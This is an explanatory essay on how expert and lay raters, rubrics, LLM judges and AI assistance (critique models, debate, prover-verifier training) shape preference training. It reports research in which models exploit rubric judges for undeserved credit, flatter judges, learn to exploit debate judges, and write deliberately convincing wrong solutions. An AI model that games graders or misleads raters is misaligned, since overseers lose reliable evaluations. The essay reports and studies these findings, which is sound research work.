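According to the paper's abstract, training a language model with this reward model improved accuracy by 22.3% and safety by 21.7%. Those figures closely match the reward model's improvement at judging pairs, so they probably don't measure how much the language model's answers improved. In a separate chart, Geng and colleagues show that the language model outperforms versions trained on other medical preference data and on rubrics in the style of Gunjal and colleagues.

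### Lawyers with and without a rubric

A rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by having lawyers judge legal work both with rubrics and by choosing the better of two pieces.

They took 30 tasks from a private benchmark belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks included drafting questions for a client interview and revising an indemnification clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, following instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, completeness and nuance. The 51 practising lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. On alternate tasks, they either scored three answers with a rubric that legal experts had written, or compared the three answers in pairs:

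| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Intended better answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

(In the first row, chance is 50% and tied rubric scores count as half. A rank correlation of 1 means the intended order and −1 means the reverse.)

The difference between the correlations looks very large partly because the researchers pooled many judgements before calculating each correlation. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels on each task. The majority of 17 independent voters is right about 93% of the time if each voter is right 66.9% of the time, and about 64% of the time if each is right 54.2% of the time. The first row better shows how much a single lawyer's judgement improved.

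Length is a more serious problem. The intended better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite the weaker answers to make them longer than the excellent ones, and brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of these pairs. The lawyers had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time, but now preferred it only 43.7% of the time. The researchers separated the effect of length, L, from everything else, Q:

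```
before:  50% + Q + L = 70.3%
after:   50% + Q − L = 43.7%

L = 13.3 points,  Q = 7.0 points
```

On this calculation, about two-thirds of the preference for excellent answers was associated with their length, and lawyers would choose the excellent answer only 57% of the time if both were equally long. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the two figures come from different sets of answers, and nobody scored the lengthened answers with a rubric. The lawyers may have had good reason to prefer longer answers, since the lengthened answers were no longer clearly worse if the extra text contained useful analysis.

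If comparisons do have an advantage beyond length, tacit knowledge may explain it. Experienced lawyers can recognise a persuasive argument or a sound strategy without being able to list what makes it good, so a rubric may omit those qualities. Answers from different quality levels earned the same number of points on about three-quarters of the criteria, which we would expect if the answers differed mainly in ways the rubrics didn't measure.

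A simpler explanation is that people find it easier to pick the better of two things than to score each one. This fits the results better, because less experienced lawyers also did better with comparisons despite having less tacit knowledge, and the advantage was smallest among the most senior. The rubrics may also have been poor tests of the six qualities mentioned in Claude's instructions.

The study covers only 30 tasks, and the answers all came from one model, with artificial differences in quality. Yang and colleagues did not train a model on either kind of judgement. The times in the table don't show which is cheaper for training, because the lawyers received finished rubrics and an LLM judge would normally do the scoring. Rubrics have the practical benefit of showing why an answer scored badly, which a vote doesn't.

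### Can a language model stand in for the expert?

Both rubric training and automated comparisons depend on an LLM judge that understands the field. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave six models the written guidelines that human experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The five tasks had 200 items each. The best average among the four models without built-in reasoning was about 69%, and the best scores on single tasks ranged from 47.5% to 86.5%.

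Telling the models to think step by step lowered every model's average. Having three models discuss their labels helped, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its labels, even when the others were right. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do much better. The tasks also involved labelling texts, not judging answers.

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested judges on 1,331 pairs of answers about Chinese law. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question. Fixed rules or a language model scored the answers, and a person then checked which answer in each pair was better. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the person and the automatic scores agreed.

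Claude Opus 4.7 chose the better answer 86.9% of the time, the best result of any judge, and 91.8% of the time when it could also see a reference answer. In a separate check on 5% of the pairs, two people agreed 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties. Claude did not necessarily judge better than the people, because the pairs had passed a filter that removed disagreements and the researchers had chosen them to have a clear difference in quality.

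Asking the judges to write their own rubrics before choosing had mixed results. GPT-4o improved from 74.6% to 75.9%, Claude fell slightly, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models wrote general criteria about clarity and completeness instead of identifying the legal points that mattered.

A good reference answer helped the small model Qwen3-8B more than training on 39,000 pairs did. The model chose correctly 75.7% of the time without either and 82.3% with a reference answer. Training raised its accuracy to 79.0% when it wrote out its judgement, but lowered it to 73.0% when the researchers turned it into an ordinary reward model. GPT-5.2 had labelled the training pairs, so the result doesn't show what the same number of expert labels would do.

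Judges were also asked to choose the best of four answers to questions from two other legal tests, each with only 50 questions. Ranking the judges by how well their chosen answers scored closely matched their ranking on the benchmark. The gains were modest: Claude Opus 4.5's choices scored 54.3 on average, compared with 51.0 for taking a single answer.

Another benchmark with the same name appeared a month earlier in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026). It started from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four models answered them using passages that only sometimes contained the necessary law. When the law was missing, the preferred answer was the one that declined to reply. Hosking and colleagues found that raters often dislike refusals, so preference votes might have rewarded an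 invented answer instead.

An LLM judge labelled the answers, producing 1,220 pairs. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs with labels from other LLM judges, about 92% kept the same preferred answer and only 1.2% reversed. But the judges could share mistakes, and no lawyers checked the labels. Length was again a problem, since a refusal is usually much shorter than an answer. Training on the original legal pairs improved one model's accuracy on the benchmark from 59.3% to only 61.9%. After the researchers rewrote answers to make the lengths more similar, training raised it to 81.8%.

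### How models exploit rubrics

As with reward models, training favours answers that the judge overrates, so the judge's error rate can become much higher than it was in a test. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked the results with three leading models from different companies.

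At the start, the weak judge agreed with a majority of this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Most of its errors came from giving too much credit. In 19.8% of science cases, it credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and in 4.4% it rejected one that the panel credited.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected:

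| | Weak judge, start → end | Strong judge, range |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

By the end, most of the new credit from the weak judge was undeserved. The strong judge made fewer mistakes and showed no upward trend. The true rates of undeserved credit could be higher, because credit for a criterion counted as undeserved only if the whole panel rejected it. The panel members are also language models, but they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

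The weak judge mainly made three kinds of errors. It gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, never stated the required point, or mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. For example, it might accept "see a doctor if you are worried" for a criterion that requires urgent care. The strong judge made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

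HealthBench results confirmed that the weak judge's scores had become misleading. The model trained with that judge reached its best HealthBench result after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, although its training reward was still rising. *Rubric Dropout* explains that a judge that is always too generous by the same amount would raise the whole score curve without changing its shape. So if the judge's score rises while a better judge's score falls, the model must be finding new ways to get higher scores from the first one.

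A second judge is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a test that needs no judge. They have the model write ten answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. If training is working, the model increasingly writes such answers without the rubric, and the gap between the two probabilities narrows. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing at roughly the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use the test to decide when to stop training.

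LLM judges can also bring back the biases that rubrics are meant to remove. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and lists wordiness and sycophancy among the biases. A model can therefore raise its score by flattering the judge, as it could with a lay rater.

A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric itself leaves something out. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained their model with the strong judge, it scored better than the original when judges used the rubrics, but judges preferred the original when they didn't have them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

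The criteria probably encouraged this, because all of those in the training data had positive weights. A longer answer could earn more points and lost none for false or irrelevant claims. The researchers found that scores on such criteria rose along with answer length and the number of claims, but they describe this evidence as correlational.

Criteria can also depend on each other, which adding up their points doesn't account for. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) cites a study of "false credit propagation", in which an answer earns points for a later step although it failed an earlier one. A rubric for the blood-pressure question might give points for stopping the tablets gradually and for taking regular readings at home, both sensible if a doctor has agreed to stop the tablets. The answer that congratulates the patient could earn those points without meeting that condition. The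 cited study suppresses the false credit by recording which criteria depend on which.

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the rubric's defects in place, and proposes repairing those defects before training. For the blood-pressure question, that would mean adding a criterion for correcting the patient's mistake and making the points for the schedule depend on meeting that criterion.

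## Can lay raters be helped to judge as well as experts?

With rubrics, a language model usually does the judging. Developers can instead keep the human rater and have a model help by looking up facts, pointing out flaws or arguing both sides. A lay rater judging the blood-pressure answers may only need to learn that the readings are normal because the tablets are working.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test whether lay people can be helped to judge as well as experts. Cotra, who proposed the test in 2021, called it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of lay people and that of experts. Lay participants try to get reliable answers from the model, using any method except asking the experts or reading what they have written. The experts only score the results at the end. Bowman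 and colleagues see this as practice for supervising models that outperform every expert, when nobody will be able to score the results.

### How much of the gap does help close?

The results of such an experiment fit into one number:

```
gap closed = (lay with help − lay alone) / (experts − lay alone)
```

Suppose lay raters choose the better of two medical answers 40% of the time, doctors do so 90% of the time, and lay raters with help do so 70% of the time. Help has then closed (70 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 60%, of the gap between lay raters and doctors. If help makes lay raters worse, this percentage is negative.

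Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest kind of help, a conversation with a chatbot that was often wrong. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from exams in many subjects or about stories of around 5,000 words that they had five minutes to consult. The last row applies the formula to the published scores:

| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Lay participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
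| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Lay participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Gap closed | 55% | 63% |

Participants did more than copy the model, whose best answers would have closed only 26% of the gap on exam questions and 41% on stories. Some asked for facts and definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer from the model wouldn't influence them. Others restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately, which exposed inconsistencies. With the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

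No experts took part, and the 90% for exams is a guess at how a committee of experts would do. The help would have closed 65% of the gap if the true figure were 85%, or 48% if it were 95%. The 93.5% for stories comes from people without a time limit, so the gap in that column reflects a lack of time more than a lack of training.

The groups also had only five people each, and the researchers left out each group's best performer because that person did better alone than the model did. Sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model, but excluding the best performers makes help look more useful than it would be for an unselected group.

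Help also made people overconfident on the exam questions. Their average confidence rose by 26 points and their accuracy by 18. When the researchers pooled the participants' answers, those with the highest possible confidence, 99%, were right only 81% of the time.

### Pointing out flaws

Preference training needs people to judge answers rather than produce them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's raters to look for flaws in summaries of short texts. Some raters saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These raters found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for raters without help, and gave the summaries lower marks.

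To check that help improved the quality of criticism as well as the quantity, the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. If the person who planted the flaw counts as an expert who would always find it, help closed about a quarter of the gap between raters and experts. The share of criticisms that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed (73% without help, 71% with it), so raters were not just accepting whatever the model suggested.

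Saunders and colleagues first tried to help raters compare answers, but found that harder to work with. This leaves a significant gap, because most preference data consists of comparisons.

OpenAI later applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise programs. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, described the bugs, and rated several criticisms of the altered program. OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

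CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on each program. Contractors working with it wrote fuller criticisms than they did alone and also reported more imaginary bugs, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. The contractors were not lay raters, since they had a median of five years' experience with Python. But the researchers noticed that they sometimes didn't know a particular software library, so even a programmer can need help with an unfamiliar part of the subject.

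The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who saw the criticism substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without criticisms, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed CriticGPT when it reported a problem that didn't exist.

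### Two helpers who disagree

A rater who can't check an answer may not be able to check a criticism of it either. Debate is meant to solve this by having two models argue for opposite answers, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters or, in a "consultancy", a single adviser could read. With human debaters and advisers, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. With language models, the figures were 78% and 80%, not a significant difference. The models quoted less of the text than people did and repeated themselves more. They were also much worse at arguing for a wrong answer, so a lone model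 adviser was less likely to mislead the judge than a lone human one.

More persuasive models would remove that protection. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger model advisers and became less accurate as a result. In debates, persuasiveness seems to have the opposite effect. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Khan and colleagues in which judges did better when researchers made the debaters more persuasive. An opponent can point out evidence that a lone adviser would hide. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in human consultancies, where judges hear from only one adviser, came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence.

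Hidden texts make debate look more useful than it may be for ordinary questions, because the judge depends on the debaters for every fact. Two newer studies with human judges used real-world claims instead. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues tested little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters:

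| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known developments, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known developments, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

If we take 100% as the expert score, debate closed 19% of the gap between lay raters and experts on COVID-19 and 28% on the little-known developments. Consultancy slightly widened the gap in both cases.

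The second result is weaker than it looks, because the debate group started below 50%, which left it more room to improve, and finished only nine points above the consultancy group. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a nine-point difference could easily be chance. A score of 57.6% on two-option questions is also not far above guessing. In the COVID-19 study, debate helped people with mainstream beliefs most, although people with sceptical beliefs presumably had more to correct.

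When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote of the judges' verdicts after the debates, the groups were right 62.5% of the time. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

### When the helper is wrong

With all of these methods, the helper may be wrong about the same things as the answer. A critic trained on the ratings of people who liked the tapering schedule might approve of it too. Raters who always follow their helper are exactly as accurate as it is. In the earlier example, lay raters were right 40% of the time and doctors 90%. Always following a helper that was right 70% of the time would close 60% of that gap, while always following one that was right 30% of the time would widen it by 20%.

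An improvement in average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose that help makes raters more accurate overall, but on questions the helper gets wrong, the share of votes for the wrong answer rises from 60% to 80%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the wrong answer's lead in the reward model would grow from 0.41 to 1.39 points, and training would push the language model harder towards it.

Experiments can measure the damage by separating the cases where the helper was right from those where it was wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, with people who checked facts in sentences written by Gemini. For each sentence, a model searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups and focused on 280 sentences about which the model was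 unsure, where its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

Search results and quotations worked best. They raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). When raters also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy was 86% where the verdict was right but significantly worse than that of unaided raters where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

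The interface guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the cited web page, so the model could not invent evidence, as Wen and colleagues' reading model had. A real quotation can still be irrelevant or come from a bad source, as the interface warned. For the blood-pressure question, a sentence from a medical guideline would probably help a lay rater more than a model's assessment of the two answers.

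Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, with one generated argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. The debate did not help raters when the model was right or hurt them when the model was wrong, perhaps because they ignored it.

Practice changed which help was useful. By a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the sentences the model was unsure about, and showing everything, including the model's verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate. The researchers also tested a combined method, which used the model's verdict when it was confident and the raters' majority verdict otherwise. It was 89.3% accurate with unaided raters and 91.3% accurate with raters who saw quotations. But the unaided figure came from the earliest round, and the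 same method reached 90.3% with practised, unaided raters, so practice may explain part of the difference.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave lay raters a different kind of help. On 122 questions about which GPT-5-mini was unsure, they showed raters the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. Raters gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but only 5.3 points on the others, which was not a significant gain. The researchers call this over-reliance, although accuracy did not fall where the model was wrong. They also noticed that raters tended to settle on the model's first suggestion even when the second was correct.

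The same study also tested having the model split each question into parts and pass the parts it had low confidence in to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories, but lowered it by almost 42 points on graduate-level science. It made no difference to spotting deception, because the model split up the topic of a conversation and included no question about whether anyone in it was being deceptive. Each result is based on a small number of questions.

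People don't always trust an assistant too much. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers used an AI assistant to check default judgments, which courts can issue when one side fails to respond to a lawsuit. The reviewers followed some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them, and its correct advice helped them more than its mistakes hurt them.

A developer can't assume that medical raters would do as well, but can find out by having doctors check a sample of assisted judgements. The most informative judgements to check are those in which raters followed the helper, since agreeing with it doesn't show that they were right. Testing raters with planted errors is cheaper, because the developer already knows the right verdict, but these errors may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes models naturally make.

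### Answers that are easier to check

The model that writes the answer can also make the rater's job easier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained for this directly by repeating three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" model learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
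3. A "sneaky" model learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The sneaky model supplies convincing errors for the verifier to learn from. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful model's solutions, even though the training used only the small verifier and no human judgements of clarity. They also became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions. Training against a checker can therefore make errors more convincing to people too. Whether it makes solutions easier or harder to judge depends on whether the reward also requires the answer to be correct.

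This limits the method to problems for which developers can tell right answers from wrong ones during training. Requiring one model to be both correct and easy to check can also reduce its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. The second model has to stay faithful to the original solution, including any mistakes.

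### From better judgements to better models

People were the judges in all the experiments with accuracy figures described so far. Many studies of debate instead use weaker language models, which are much cheaper than human judges but may not respond as people do. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to people and to language models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not a significant change) and that of Google's small Gemma 3 model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An experiment could therefore suggest that debate works or that it does harm, depending on which model is the judge.

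Most studies that go on to train a model also use models as judges. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with debates judged by a weaker model improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, models trained with debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise treats debate mainly as a source of training labels rather than as help for people.

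None of the studies with human judges compared a model trained on assisted judgements with one trained on unassisted judgements. McAleese and colleagues say this comparison would be the ideal test of CriticGPT but would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but acknowledged that a critic might instead introduce consistent new biases into the labels.

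CriticGPT's own training is a partial exception. Most of the contractors who rated its criticisms had planted the bug themselves, so they knew what a good criticism should mention. Raters agreed less about criticisms of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those ratings did much worse in automated tests. In that case, giving raters the answer in advance did produce a better model, but the answer came from a person, not from a model that might have been wrong.

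## Whose judgement should count when the disagreement is about taste?

There is no answer key for whether a page of fiction is good, so nobody can establish it the way doctors can establish whether a patient with normal readings still needs blood-pressure tablets. If trained readers and the general public prefer different pages, a developer has to decide whose preference to train on.

### Trained and general readers

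Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitate 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. The 28 writers and 516 general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work, and the general readers had college degrees but no special training in writing.

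The study reports preferences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, in this case the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and anything below 1 favours the human passage. If p is the share of choices that went to AI:

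```
odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²
```

The square makes preferences look stronger than they are. Trained readers had an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality, which the researchers describe as roughly an eight-fold preference for human writing. By this formula, they chose the human passage about 73% of the time, or less than three times as often as the AI one. The table gives the odds ratios, with the share of choices that went to AI in brackets:

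| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Better written, fine-tuned models | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned models | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

When the AI passages came from prompted models, trained and general readers disagreed about which passages were better written. Trained readers agreed with each other far more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 on quality compared with 0.08. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low figure to general readers' varied tastes. Agreement would also be low if many readers had no settled preference, but random votes alone would not favour AI. Having the same readers judge the same pairs again would help tell differences in taste from random votes.

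For the fine-tuned rows, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups preferred these AI passages. An automatic detector recognised 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, trained readers tended to reject those the detector rated most machine-like, while general readers did not. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of this effect. Trained readers may also have recognised a machine's style and voted against it, whatever they thought of the writing.

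The fine-tuned result depends on only 30 AI passages, one per author, and these were compared with exercises that emerging writers were paid to write, not with the authors' own work. Still, the improvement came from training on accomplished authors' books, without any ratings. General readers already leaned towards the prompted AI passages, so training on their votes would have done little to reduce the model's clichés. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned passages, so part of the disagreement disappeared when the writing changed.

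Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report a follow-up with the same 28 writers and 131 general readers. They count the majority verdict on each pair instead of individual votes:

| AI passage judged better written | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers | 17% of pairs | 62% |
| General readers | 56% | 69% |

Trained readers moved 45 points towards AI, and general readers moved 13. The design and the writers were the same as in the first study, so this is not an independent replication. The trained readers' kappas also match those in the first study, so these are probably the same judgements counted differently. Taking the majority vote makes a preference look stronger. If each of three readers independently chooses the human passage 73% of the time, the majority chooses it about 82% of the time.

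### Different tastes or missed faults?

The readers also had to explain their choices. General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow, while trained readers wrote longer explanations and pointed to narrative voice, imagery and syntax. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long". Wallace was famous for very long sentences, so the complaint would be a mistake as a judgement of resemblance, but it is hard to dispute as a description of what the passage was like to read.

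Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, treat such differences as differences in weight. In their basic model, each reader scores a text by adding up its features, and readers differ in how much each feature counts:

```
score for a reader = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + …
```

Suppose one passage scores 0.9 for readability and 0.3 for originality, while another scores 0.5 and 0.8. A reader who weights readability at 0.8 and originality at 0.2 gives the first passage 0.78 and the second 0.56. A second reader, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, gives them 0.48 and 0.71, which reverses the order. Yet the two readers agree on how readable and original each passage is. By contrast, Wu and Aji's crowdworkers missed serious errors even when asked only about accuracy.

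Marco and colleagues estimated real readers' priorities from five existing datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story and trained a separate model to predict each reader's choices, using a method that allows features to interact. They then sorted the readers into two clusters by which features mattered most. One cluster consisted mainly of lay readers, who seemed to like rich vocabulary and elaborate sentences as long as the text remained readable. The other consisted mainly of critics and writers, whose choices depended more on the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and changes in emotional tone. Literature students fell into both clusters.

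The match between the clusters and readers' expertise is striking because the sorting used no information about their training. But the two kinds of reader judged different stories. Most lay readers compared film synopses by ordinary writers with synopses by a small model. The critics compared work by the novelist Patricio Pron, or stories from *The New Yorker*, with AI writing. A feature can affect readers' choices only if it varies among the stories they read, so some of the difference between the clusters may come from the stories.

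Other evidence suggests that lay and expert tastes partly overlap. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), an LLM judge's scores for novelty matched both expert and crowd preferences, but its scores for how well expressions suited their context matched only the crowd's. The researchers suggest that the groups may differ in how well they recognise expressions that don't fit, in which case part of the disagreement would be about perception rather than taste.

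### Three jobs for a rater

A developer who knows why people disagree still has to decide what to do about it. Coyne argues that the right response depends on the raters' job. They may extend the designers' judgement, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, on the public's behalf, how a model should behave.

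| Raters' job | Whom to choose | What disagreement means | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Error, which designers can correct | Majority is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Somebody is probably wrong | Majority may be enough |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Part of what the developer wants to measure | Keep the percentages |
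| Exercise authority | A random or representative group | A legitimate difference | By a rule that people can accept as fair |

In the original blood-pressure example, where 73 of 100 raters preferred the agreeing answer, the outcome would depend on which job the raters were doing. If they were extending the designers' judgement, the designers could overrule all 73. If they were judging whether the advice was sound, the votes of any doctors among them should count for more, and a majority would be useful only if most raters were likely to be right. If they were showing what the public likes, 73% would itself be the finding. If they had authority, the designers would have a reason to follow their vote even if they disagreed with it.

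Authority is the hardest of these to establish. Coyne sees no reason why a single crowdworker should have any. A group might, like a small legislature, if it represents the population and the designers have agreed to be guided by it. Users who rate answers with a thumbs up or down meet neither condition. They select themselves, so they aren't a representative group, and OpenAI did not treat their approval as binding when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, which users had reacted well to.

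The job also affects how developers should word the question. Raters use their own knowledge to judge whether a statement is true, but their sense of other people's views to judge whether most people would find it offensive. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which 3,603 people in five countries were told to judge by their "own thoughts and feelings" instead of an external rubric. Rejecting these raters for disagreeing with one another would make little sense.

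Many instructions don't tell raters whose standards to apply. OpenAI asked its contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that a contractor could judge this by the company's standards, the community's or their own. He suspects this confusion partly explains why raters often disagree. Another mistake is to ask for the community's view and then remove raters who disagree with the designers. A company that did this could also present its own decisions as the public's and avoid some of the blame for them.

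### One medical answer, several judges

The answer that corrects the blood-pressure patient raises at least three questions, and each calls for a different judge.

Doctors should decide whether a medical answer is correct. Coyne uses a similar example, whether a medication dosage is right, and treats it as a question of fact on which the designers know no more than the people they hire.

Patients are better judges than cardiologists of whether a medical answer is clear. A cardiologist already knows what the answer means and may not notice where other people would get lost. In Afolabi and colleagues' small study, lay ratings of clarity and physicians' ratings of accuracy ranked the models in opposite orders. But patients can think they have understood an answer when they haven't. It would be safer to ask them what they would do with their tablets the next day than to ask whether the answer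 was clear.

Coyne would mostly leave style, including tone, to the designers, because there is no factual answer to whether a model should sound excited or neutral, and the company has an interest in how its product sounds. He allows that raters may know more about what customers like. But tone can affect what a patient does, since someone who feels scolded may stop reading before the advice to see a doctor.

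Experts in communication can help predict how users will react to a reply. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three of the researchers, including a senior communications professor, each made 1,050 ratings of conversations. They mostly agreed, but they considered their disagreements reasonable and declined to treat their ratings as the correct answers. If a user says that a reply felt condescending, it would be odd for an expert to insist that it didn't. Since a model can speak differently to different people, a developer could let users choose a tone instead of looking for a single best one.

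Some questions affect people other than the user. Whether it is offensive to repeat a slur from a song lyric depends on a community's standards, so Coyne recommends consulting the community. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) also treats offensiveness as a subject on which disagreement may reflect genuine differences of opinion, whereas legal texts often need experts who can apply specialised concepts consistently.

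Coyne's most debatable example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that who won is an objective fact, but would have representatives of the public decide whether the model should answer, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. However, a majority could then vote to keep a model silent about something true. Representatives might reasonably decide which subjects a model should avoid, but their vote would not make a false answer acceptable.

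### Against leaving it to experts

Experts may reward qualities that the intended reader can't use. The thoroughness that a cardiologist admires may make an answer too dense for a patient, as Wallace's sentences were for that general reader. Developers can reduce this problem by asking doctors to judge only accuracy, but someone still has to decide how much accurate detail to leave out.

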